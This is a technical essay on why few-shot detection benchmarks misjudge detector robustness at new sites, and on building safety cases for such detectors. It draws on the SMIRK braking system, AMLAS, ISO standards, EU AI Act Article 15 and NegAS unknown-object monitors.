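The new version ranks all four scallops above its only false alarm, so AP rises from 62.5 to 100. But at the cut-off of 0.5, it finds two scallops where the old version found three. A cut-off of 0.35 would find all four without a false alarm, but the user would need labelled images to discover that. If confidence falls when the detector moves from the bay to the reef, the same mismatch between AP and the number of scallops found can occur without any update.

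Tighter boxes can also raise mAP without reducing misses. Suppose a detector finds 60% of the scallops with no false detections, and each box has an IoU of 0.67. The boxes count as correct at four of the ten usual thresholds, so mAP is 0.6 × 4/10, or 24%. If training improves every IoU to 0.87, the boxes pass eight thresholds and mAP doubles to 48%, but the detector still misses 40% of the scallops.

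Because mAP averages over classes, it can hide a loss in the class that matters most. If nine classes gain three points each and a tenth, such as pedestrians, loses 15, mAP still rises by 1.2.

### Which errors inflate the estimate and which deflate it

The table orders these errors by their usual effect on estimates of how well a detector will work in an unfamiliar place. The sizes of these effects come from different models and tests, so they cannot be added together.

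| Source of error | Usual effect | Size where measured |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt lists only the classes present | inflates | 8.2 to 12.2 mAP on ODinW-13 |
| Pretraining covers the test style | inflates | 5.4 points on sketches from the most similar images alone |
| Examples chosen with extra labels | inflates | 1.7 AP with five examples |
| Copies of test images in pretraining | inflates slightly | 0.1 mAP on radar images, at most about 1 point on sketches |
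| Single draw of examples | either | standard deviation of 5.4 mAP |
| Wording of class names | either | +12.2 mAP on RUOD, −16.1 on CARPK |
| Artistic or artificial shift in place of a new site | either | unknown |
| Missing labels in the examples | deflates | 1.5 to 2.7 mAP for YOLOv8 |
| Copies within the ordinary training and test sets | deflates | unknown |

Some errors matter less for robustness than for accuracy because they affect both domains. For example, YOLO's standard evaluation code joins the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines instead of steps, which Robicheaux and colleagues found can raise scores by as much as 3.4 points. If a team uses the same code in the bay and on the reef, much of this increase may cancel out when the team compares the two scores. The effect of leaving out absent classes is less likely to cancel out, because it grows with the number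 of false alarms, which may be higher at the new site.

Copies of training images in the ordinary test data lower the robustness estimate because they raise the score before the shift. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in a 2023 audit that ImageNet's training set contains near copies of 2.7% of its validation images. Models trained on ImageNet may therefore look slightly too accurate on familiar photographs, which makes their drop in accuracy on sketches look too large. Ramos and colleagues observed that leaked images can also lower a score directly if the two datasets label them differently.

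Detection tests also put vision-language models at a disadvantage. Gemini and Qwen often give no confidence scores, so Robicheaux and colleagues set every missing score to 1.0, which provides no useful ranking for computing mAP. They also gave an image an AP of zero if its request failed for being too large. A user who needs only a list of boxes and can send a smaller request might get better results than the benchmark suggests.

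## Safety assurance for deployment settings that were not tested

Someone has to decide whether the evidence justifies using a detector in a new place. Safety engineers set out the reasons for such a decision in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The same reasoning applies to a detector that surveys scallops, where a miss injures nobody, and to one that looks for people in front of a car or a harvester.

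### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres". The context is where and when the claim applies. The evidence consists of test results, data records and reviews, and the argument is the reasoning from this evidence to the claim.

The most important part of the context for an automated system is its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work. Test results from a sandy bay support a claim about sandy bays. If the domain also includes reefs, the argument needs a further step to explain why the results should hold there, and K-shot benchmarks provide no evidence for that step.

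### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for car electronics, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. But a detector that overlooks a pedestrian in an unusual coat may be working exactly as built. ISO 21448, often called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers such failures. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard's process, based on a draft. Developers first list the known scenarios in which the system could cause harm and test it in them. They then search for unknown ones, add any they find to the list, and estimate how likely the system is to meet those still unknown. If the remaining risk is too high, they must change the system. Encrusted scallops would be an unknown scenario for a survey team that has seen only clean ones.

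In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults. According to ISO, it describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a safety claim, but does not cover specific methods such as deep neural networks in detail. Developers therefore have to work out for themselves what evidence a detector adapted with ten examples would need. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also requires a safety case.

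*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out AMLAS, the most detailed assurance procedure for a learned component. AMLAS has six stages and produces 34 documents and datasets as evidence.

1. Define the component's role in the system and the scope of its safety case.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
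3. Specify and collect the data, in separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Train the model and check it on the internal test data.
5. Verify it on data that did not influence the training in any way.
6. Integrate it into the system and test the whole in the operational design domain.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS assumes developers train the model once on labelled data before using it. Fine-tuning on ten labelled scallops fits this description, but pretraining on millions of captioned web images fits it less well because the survey team neither specified nor collected those images.

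### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that these systems achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the environment where they operate. Providers must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use.

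Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on how much accuracy may vary between places. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods whose development the Commission is to encourage. The article does not prevent a provider from declaring a figure measured at one site and selling the system for use at another, although Article 10 requires datasets to take account of the geographical setting where the provider intends the system to be used. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

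The duties do not apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists the first date as originally 2 August 2026. Annex III covers stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and employment, and the later date applies to products in Section A of Annex I, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cars are in Section B, and the Act leaves products in that section mostly to their own safety laws.

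*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which changed the dates, gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the changes. It also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. The system's intended purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A scallop counter or a detector that checks steel for cosmetic flaws would not qualify. A detector that stops a harvester when a person is in front of it probably would.

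### SMIRK, a published safety case for a pedestrian detector

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that Borg and colleagues built to demonstrate a complete safety case. It runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against using it in a real vehicle. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one and a monitor accepts the detection, the system brakes.

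The operational design domain is deliberately limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at speeds of up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. Borg and colleagues generated images for 4,928 pedestrian scenarios that vary systematically in distance, walking speed and direction.

They also wrote data requirements, some of which few-shot benchmarks would not meet. One requires every pedestrian in the images to be correctly labelled, but in the NTIRE challenge, each CARPK training image had only one of its many cars labelled. Another requires the data to include the complete range of environmental conditions in the domain. A training set of ten scallops from one bay cannot meet this requirement if the domain includes a reef.

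The simulator offers only eight pedestrian figures, so Borg and colleagues divided them among training, testing and verification. The detector trained on three, the developers tested it on two others, and engineers who had not helped to develop the model verified it on the last three. Verification therefore includes a small distribution shift, because the pedestrians are new, though the road, light and camera stay the same.

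Even this small change increased the detector's false alarms. Borg and colleagues had set its confidence cut-off at 0.448 to allow one false detection per 1,000 development images. At distances of up to 80 metres, it made 4.2 per 1,000 on the internal test data and 2.1 on the verification data, both above the required maximum of one. The internal test errors came from cones and spheres, shapes missing from the training images.

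### What SMIRK's monitor costs

The monitor is meant to catch such errors. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder was trained on the development images, so it should reconstruct familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, the system rejects the detection. The table shows the monitor's effect within 80 metres.

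| Data | False detections: detector alone / with monitor | Missed pedestrians: detector alone / with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test, two figures | 444 / 13 | 173 / 193 |
| Verification, three figures | 330 / 23 | 210 / 2,972 |

With the monitor, SMIRK rejected all the cones, spheres and other shapes. The remaining false detections were pedestrians with badly placed boxes, for whom braking would have been correct. But the monitor added 2,762 misses on the verification data, compared with 20 on the internal test data. Of the 2,762, 2,546 involved one figure, a male construction worker. The system missed him in 3.8% of his images, up from 0.1% without the monitor.

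All three verification figures were new to the autoencoder, but the businesswoman accounted for only 13 of the extra misses. The number of extra misses the monitor caused therefore depended on details of appearance that the developers could not have predicted from their internal tests. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs can distinguish an unfamiliar traffic cone from an unfamiliar pedestrian only if it reconstructs one better than the other.

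Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but one result is open to question because they use two different limits for missed pedestrians. Their written requirement allows the system to miss a pedestrian in two or more frames in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but their results use a limit of 3%. With the monitor, the rate on the verification data was 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. Without the monitor, the rate was 0.13%, but the system made too many false detections.

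In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with other objects. Only four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios used the construction worker, far too few to reveal a problem that affects one image in 26. Even if those four had been chosen at random, four successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

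A simulator also makes false alarms look rarer than they would be on a road, because the scene contains only what a developer puts there. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the data and deployment stages to change most for a real vehicle.

### The argument from site A to site B

Suppose the survey team wants to claim that its adapted detector, at the confidence cut-off it uses, misses at most 10% of scallops on the reef (site B). If all its labels come from the bay (site A), the argument for that claim needs five premises.

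| Premise | K-shot scores | Shifted benchmarks | Labelled test at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The team knows the detector's miss rate at A in each condition | partly | no | not needed |
| 2. The team knows how common each condition is at B | no | no | yes |
| 3. In each condition, the objects at B look like those at A | no | no | yes |
| 4. The detector responds to the objects, whatever their surroundings | no | partly | yes |
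| 5. Conditions at B stay the same | no | no | only while the test lasts |

K-shot scores give only partial support for the first premise, even when the benchmark images come from site A. They average over all conditions, and mAP does not show how many objects the detector misses at a given cut-off. Only 1% of the bay's scallops are encrusted, so to measure the miss rate for encrusted scallops, the team would have to label about 2,900 scallops to get 29 encrusted ones. On the reef, about 97 would be enough.

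Unlabelled footage can help with the second premise, because a diver or a biologist can estimate how common sponges are without drawing bounding boxes. It helps less with the third, because two sponges may look alike to a biologist and still affect the detector differently.

Shifted benchmarks bear most on the fourth premise, but their results are mostly discouraging. In the COCO-DC tests, two of three open-set detectors lost accuracy when only the background changed. The infrared experiments with fully fine-tuned conventional detectors suggest that adapting a detector to a single bay could make it more dependent on the background.

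Without labels from the reef, the argument fails at premises 3 and 4. Even with excellent evidence for the first two, the team can be wrong about the miss rate, for example if the reef's sponges were thicker or the detector had learned to detect a disc on sand. Field results cannot replace the missing labels. The weed detectors scored 57.8 when moved from one crop to another and 7.5 when moved in the opposite direction, so results from a similar move elsewhere are a poor basis for a safety claim.

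A labelled test at B measures the miss rate directly, so premises 1 to 4 are no longer necessary. The fifth is still needed because conditions at B can change after the test. Algae may grow over the shells by autumn, or a storm may cloud the water, and the measured miss rate might no longer apply.

### Acceptance tests by condition

The simplest remedy is to label some objects at the new site and require the detector to pass a test there before use. If the detector finds all 29 scallops in a random sample from the reef, the earlier small-sample calculation supports an upper limit of 10% on its overall miss rate. The detector could still perform badly in a condition that is rare on the reef, so a safety case may need a separate limit for each condition.

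If the team wants 95% overall confidence that the detector meets the 10% limit in each of four conditions, it can allow each test a 1.25% chance of passing a detector that exceeds the limit. Each condition then requires 42 scallops without a miss, because 0.9⁴² is about 1.2%. That makes 168 labelled scallops in total, and the team has to seek out the rare conditions.

Much smaller tests are enough to reveal large failures. The detector in the two-site example misses 60% of encrusted scallops, so it has only a 1% chance of finding all five in a test of five. Such a test would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

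A good detector can also fail a strict test. One with a true miss rate of 5% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 scallops. If the team allows one miss, it needs 46 scallops for the same 10% limit, and this detector passes 32% of the time. The team should choose the number of scallops and allowed misses before it sees any results, because otherwise it could keep adding scallops until the detector happens to pass.

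The objects must be independent, so the scallops should come from many photographs. The result applies only to the tested version of the detector, so the team must repeat the test if it changes the weights, the prompt or the cut-off.

### Staged deployment

A team can start with limited use of the detector and expand it as results come in, rather than relying on a single test. If people review only the boxes that the detector draws, they will find false alarms but not the objects it missed, so they also need to look through a random sample of the raw images.

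If people fully check one image in ten on the reef, where the detector misses 18% of scallops, each scallop has a 1.8% chance of being in a checked image and missed by the detector. People would therefore find the first miss after about 56 scallops on average. With a miss rate of 0.1%, they would find it after about 10,000.

Human supervision can also limit the harm during the trial, but it protects against SMIRK's misses much better than against its false alarms. In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues judged that a driver could usually compensate for a missed pedestrian by braking, but would have no chance to counteract sudden braking for an object that isn't there.

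For severe hazards, the number of test encounters required soon becomes impractical. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. Those encounters must also come from the conditions in which the system will be used next. A trial that begins on easy dives and expands to harder ones changes those conditions, so each expansion needs new evidence.

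### A narrower operating domain

A team can also narrow its safety claim instead of changing the detector. For example, SMIRK missed 294 images of children, or 0.6%, within the 80 metres for which Borg and colleagues set requirements. Beyond 80 metres, it missed 24% and produced 507 of its 512 false detections for children. Borg and colleagues could exclude these longer distances from the claim because a child that far away is only a few pixels high and the car still has time to get closer.

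The system or its operator must be able to recognise the excluded conditions. SMIRK can enforce a distance limit because its radar measures distance separately from the camera. The survey team could not restrict its detector to clean scallops, because somebody would first have to find the encrusted scallops that the detector misses.

It could restrict the detector to stretches of reef where divers estimate that sponges cover at most 5% of the scallops. With the earlier miss rates, the detector would miss 3.2% of scallops (0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 0.2%) instead of 18%. This calculation still assumes that the miss rate in each condition is the same on the reef as in the bay. A narrower domain makes premise 2 easier to satisfy but provides no evidence for premises 3 and 4.

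### Estimating accuracy without labels

The detector's confidence scores can be used to estimate its accuracy on unlabelled images from the new site, which are easy to collect. If boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time, then about 80 of 100 such boxes should contain scallops. However, the relationship between confidence and accuracy can change at a new site, making the estimate unreliable. SMIRK's fixed cut-off produced up to four times the expected number of false detections when only the objects changed. The average confidence of the boxes also does not account for scallops the detector missed.

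Comparing two detectors can reveal some of the misses. If the second finds 100 scallops and the first finds 90 of those, the first appears to miss 10%. Ecologists use the same logic to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The estimate is reliable only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently, but detectors tend to miss the same objects.

Suppose two detectors with the miss rates from the two-site example are run on 1,000 reef scallops, of which 300 are encrusted. Suppose also that, within each condition, the detectors make independent mistakes and no false detections.

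| | Scallops | Found by each detector | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrusted | 300 | 120 | 48 |
| Clean | 700 | 699 | 697 |
| Total | 1,000 | 819 | 745 |

The first detector finds 745 of the second's 819 scallops, so its estimated miss rate is 9%, but its true rate is 18%. The estimate is too low because it covers only the scallops that the second detector found, which include only 120 of the 300 encrusted ones. Both detectors miss the same 108 encrusted scallops. Two open-set detectors with similar web pretraining would probably share even more of their mistakes, which would lower the estimate further.

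No method of this kind can be reliable for every possible site. If the empty shells on one reef look just like the living scallops on another, the detector gives the same output for both, and any estimate based on that output is also the same. The λ term in the Ben-David bound measures this difference in correct labels between sites.

The team could paste cut-out scallops from the bay onto photographs of the reef and count how many the detector misses. This would provide some labelled evidence without a search for scallops on the reef, because the team would know where every pasted scallop is. It would test premise 4, since only the surroundings change, though the cut edges might help or hinder the detector. A poor result would be a good reason not to deploy the detector, but a good result would leave premise 3 untested because the pasted scallops would lack the reef's sponges.

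### Monitors for unknown objects

Open-set detectors also need a different kind of monitor, because they tend to assign unrequested objects to one of the requested classes. *NegAS* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) gives YOLO-World and Grounding DINO a list of negative labels, which name objects that resemble the requested classes but don't belong to them. A box's score is its highest match with a requested class minus its highest match with a negative label. A box that matches "scallop" at 0.70 and "sea squirt" at 0.10 scores 0.60, while one that matches them at 0.70 and 0.65 scores only 0.05.

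A language model proposes the negative labels. The method keeps those that look similar to the known objects according to CLIP, then selects the 20 whose meanings differ most from the requested names. Training changes only the vectors of the text prompt. An extra loss trains the detector not to identify a background region as a known object when the region resembles a negative label.

The table shows the share of unknown objects accepted as known when the cut-off is set to accept 95% of known objects, so lower is better. The known classes come from VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, or from BDD, the driving dataset.

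| Known classes → unknown objects | YOLO-World | with tuned prompt | with NegAS | Grounding DINO | with NegAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC → COCO | 21.3 | 13.9 | 9.9 | 11.7 | 7.2 |
| VOC → OpenImages | 48.8 | 47.0 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 24.3 |
| BDD → COCO | 40.4 | 47.0 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 17.8 |
| BDD → OpenImages | 8.2 | 15.1 | 3.6 | 21.6 | 11.5 |

NegAS helps in every row, but its error rate ranges from 3.6% to 24.3%, depending on which objects are known and unknown. For the VOC classes, Zhang and colleagues explain the variation by noting that the unknown COCO classes had an average text similarity of 0.65 to their nearest negative label, compared with 0.40 for those from OpenImages. The monitor works best on unknown objects that resemble the negative labels chosen in advance.

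Ordinary prompt tuning made YOLO-World worse at rejecting unknown objects on BDD, although it raised mAP on the known classes from 22.5 to 26.1. On VOC, it improved both. Adapting an open-set detector can therefore weaken a safeguard while raising known-class mAP. Zhang and colleagues tuned on full training sets, so the effect of tuning on ten examples could be smaller or larger.

Performance also depends on settings that are hard to choose at a new site. With 30 negative labels instead of 20, the share of unknown OpenImages objects that the detector misclassified as VOC classes rose from 23.3% to 38.2%. A team without labelled unknown objects from the reef could not tell how many negative labels to use.

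Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms where unknown objects are common. Suppose the detector draws boxes around 100 scallops and 300 other animals on the reef. At a false-positive rate of 24.3%, the monitor keeps 95 scallops and 73 other animals, so only 57% of the remaining boxes are correct. In the bay, with 20 other animals for every 100 scallops, 95% of the remaining boxes would be correct.

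Either kind of monitor can only reject boxes that the detector has proposed, so it cannot recover a missed scallop. It may also add misses by rejecting correct detections. An encrusted scallop might well match "sponge" better than "scallop", just as SMIRK's monitor rejected the construction worker. In a braking system, rejecting a detection means not braking, which is safe if the object is a cone but dangerous if it is a person.

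A monitor for the whole scene could instead warn an operator that the car has left its operational design domain. Borg and colleagues first gave their autoencoder the full image, and it showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog but could not pick out small objects such as cones. For the survey team, a similar monitor would probably sound an alarm on every reef image, since rock looks nothing like sand. The alarm would correctly signal the second shift, but it would not show whether the detector can still find scallops.

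### Pretraining as evidence and as an obstacle

Supporters of web-pretrained detectors can cite their results under distribution shift. The large GLIP scored three times as high on COCO-O as a conventional detector trained on COCO, and CLIP-based classifiers handled distortions designed to be unfamiliar. Web pretraining data may also include conditions missing from ten local examples, such as encrusted shells or thick fog. On this view, a detector trained on varied images is a safer choice for an untested site than one trained on fully documented images from a single place.

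SMIRK gives this view some support. Borg and colleagues trained its detector without pretrained weights and recorded how they produced every image. Even with this documentation, the detector mistook cones for pedestrians.

The opposing view is that a safety case must explain why the system should work in conditions that nobody has tested, and that this is impossible when the training data are unknown. The survey team can write the data requirements and records that AMLAS calls for to cover its ten scallops, but not the millions of web images used to train the detector. The team cannot say whether those images included any encrusted shells or how people had labelled them. AMLAS also requires that verification data have no influence on training, and the team would struggle to show this for public test images.

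An attacker could plant images on the web that make a model trained on them fail when a rare pattern appears, and ordinary tests would almost never contain that pattern. Article 15 requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures against the manipulation of training data and pretrained components.

Testing on new photographs from the deployment site removes part of the difficulty, because photographs that the team takes after the model's release and keeps private cannot have been in the pretraining data. The limits from such a test hold however the detector was trained, so a large enough test can justify a claim about common conditions even if the team does not know what the web data contained.

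The two views conflict mainly over rare conditions. When a team cannot collect enough examples to test a condition, it has to argue from what the detector learned in training. Broad pretraining makes the detector more likely to work in that condition, but the team cannot say how much more likely without records of the pretraining data. A safety case needs either that figure or a safeguard that works without it, such as a driver who can brake.
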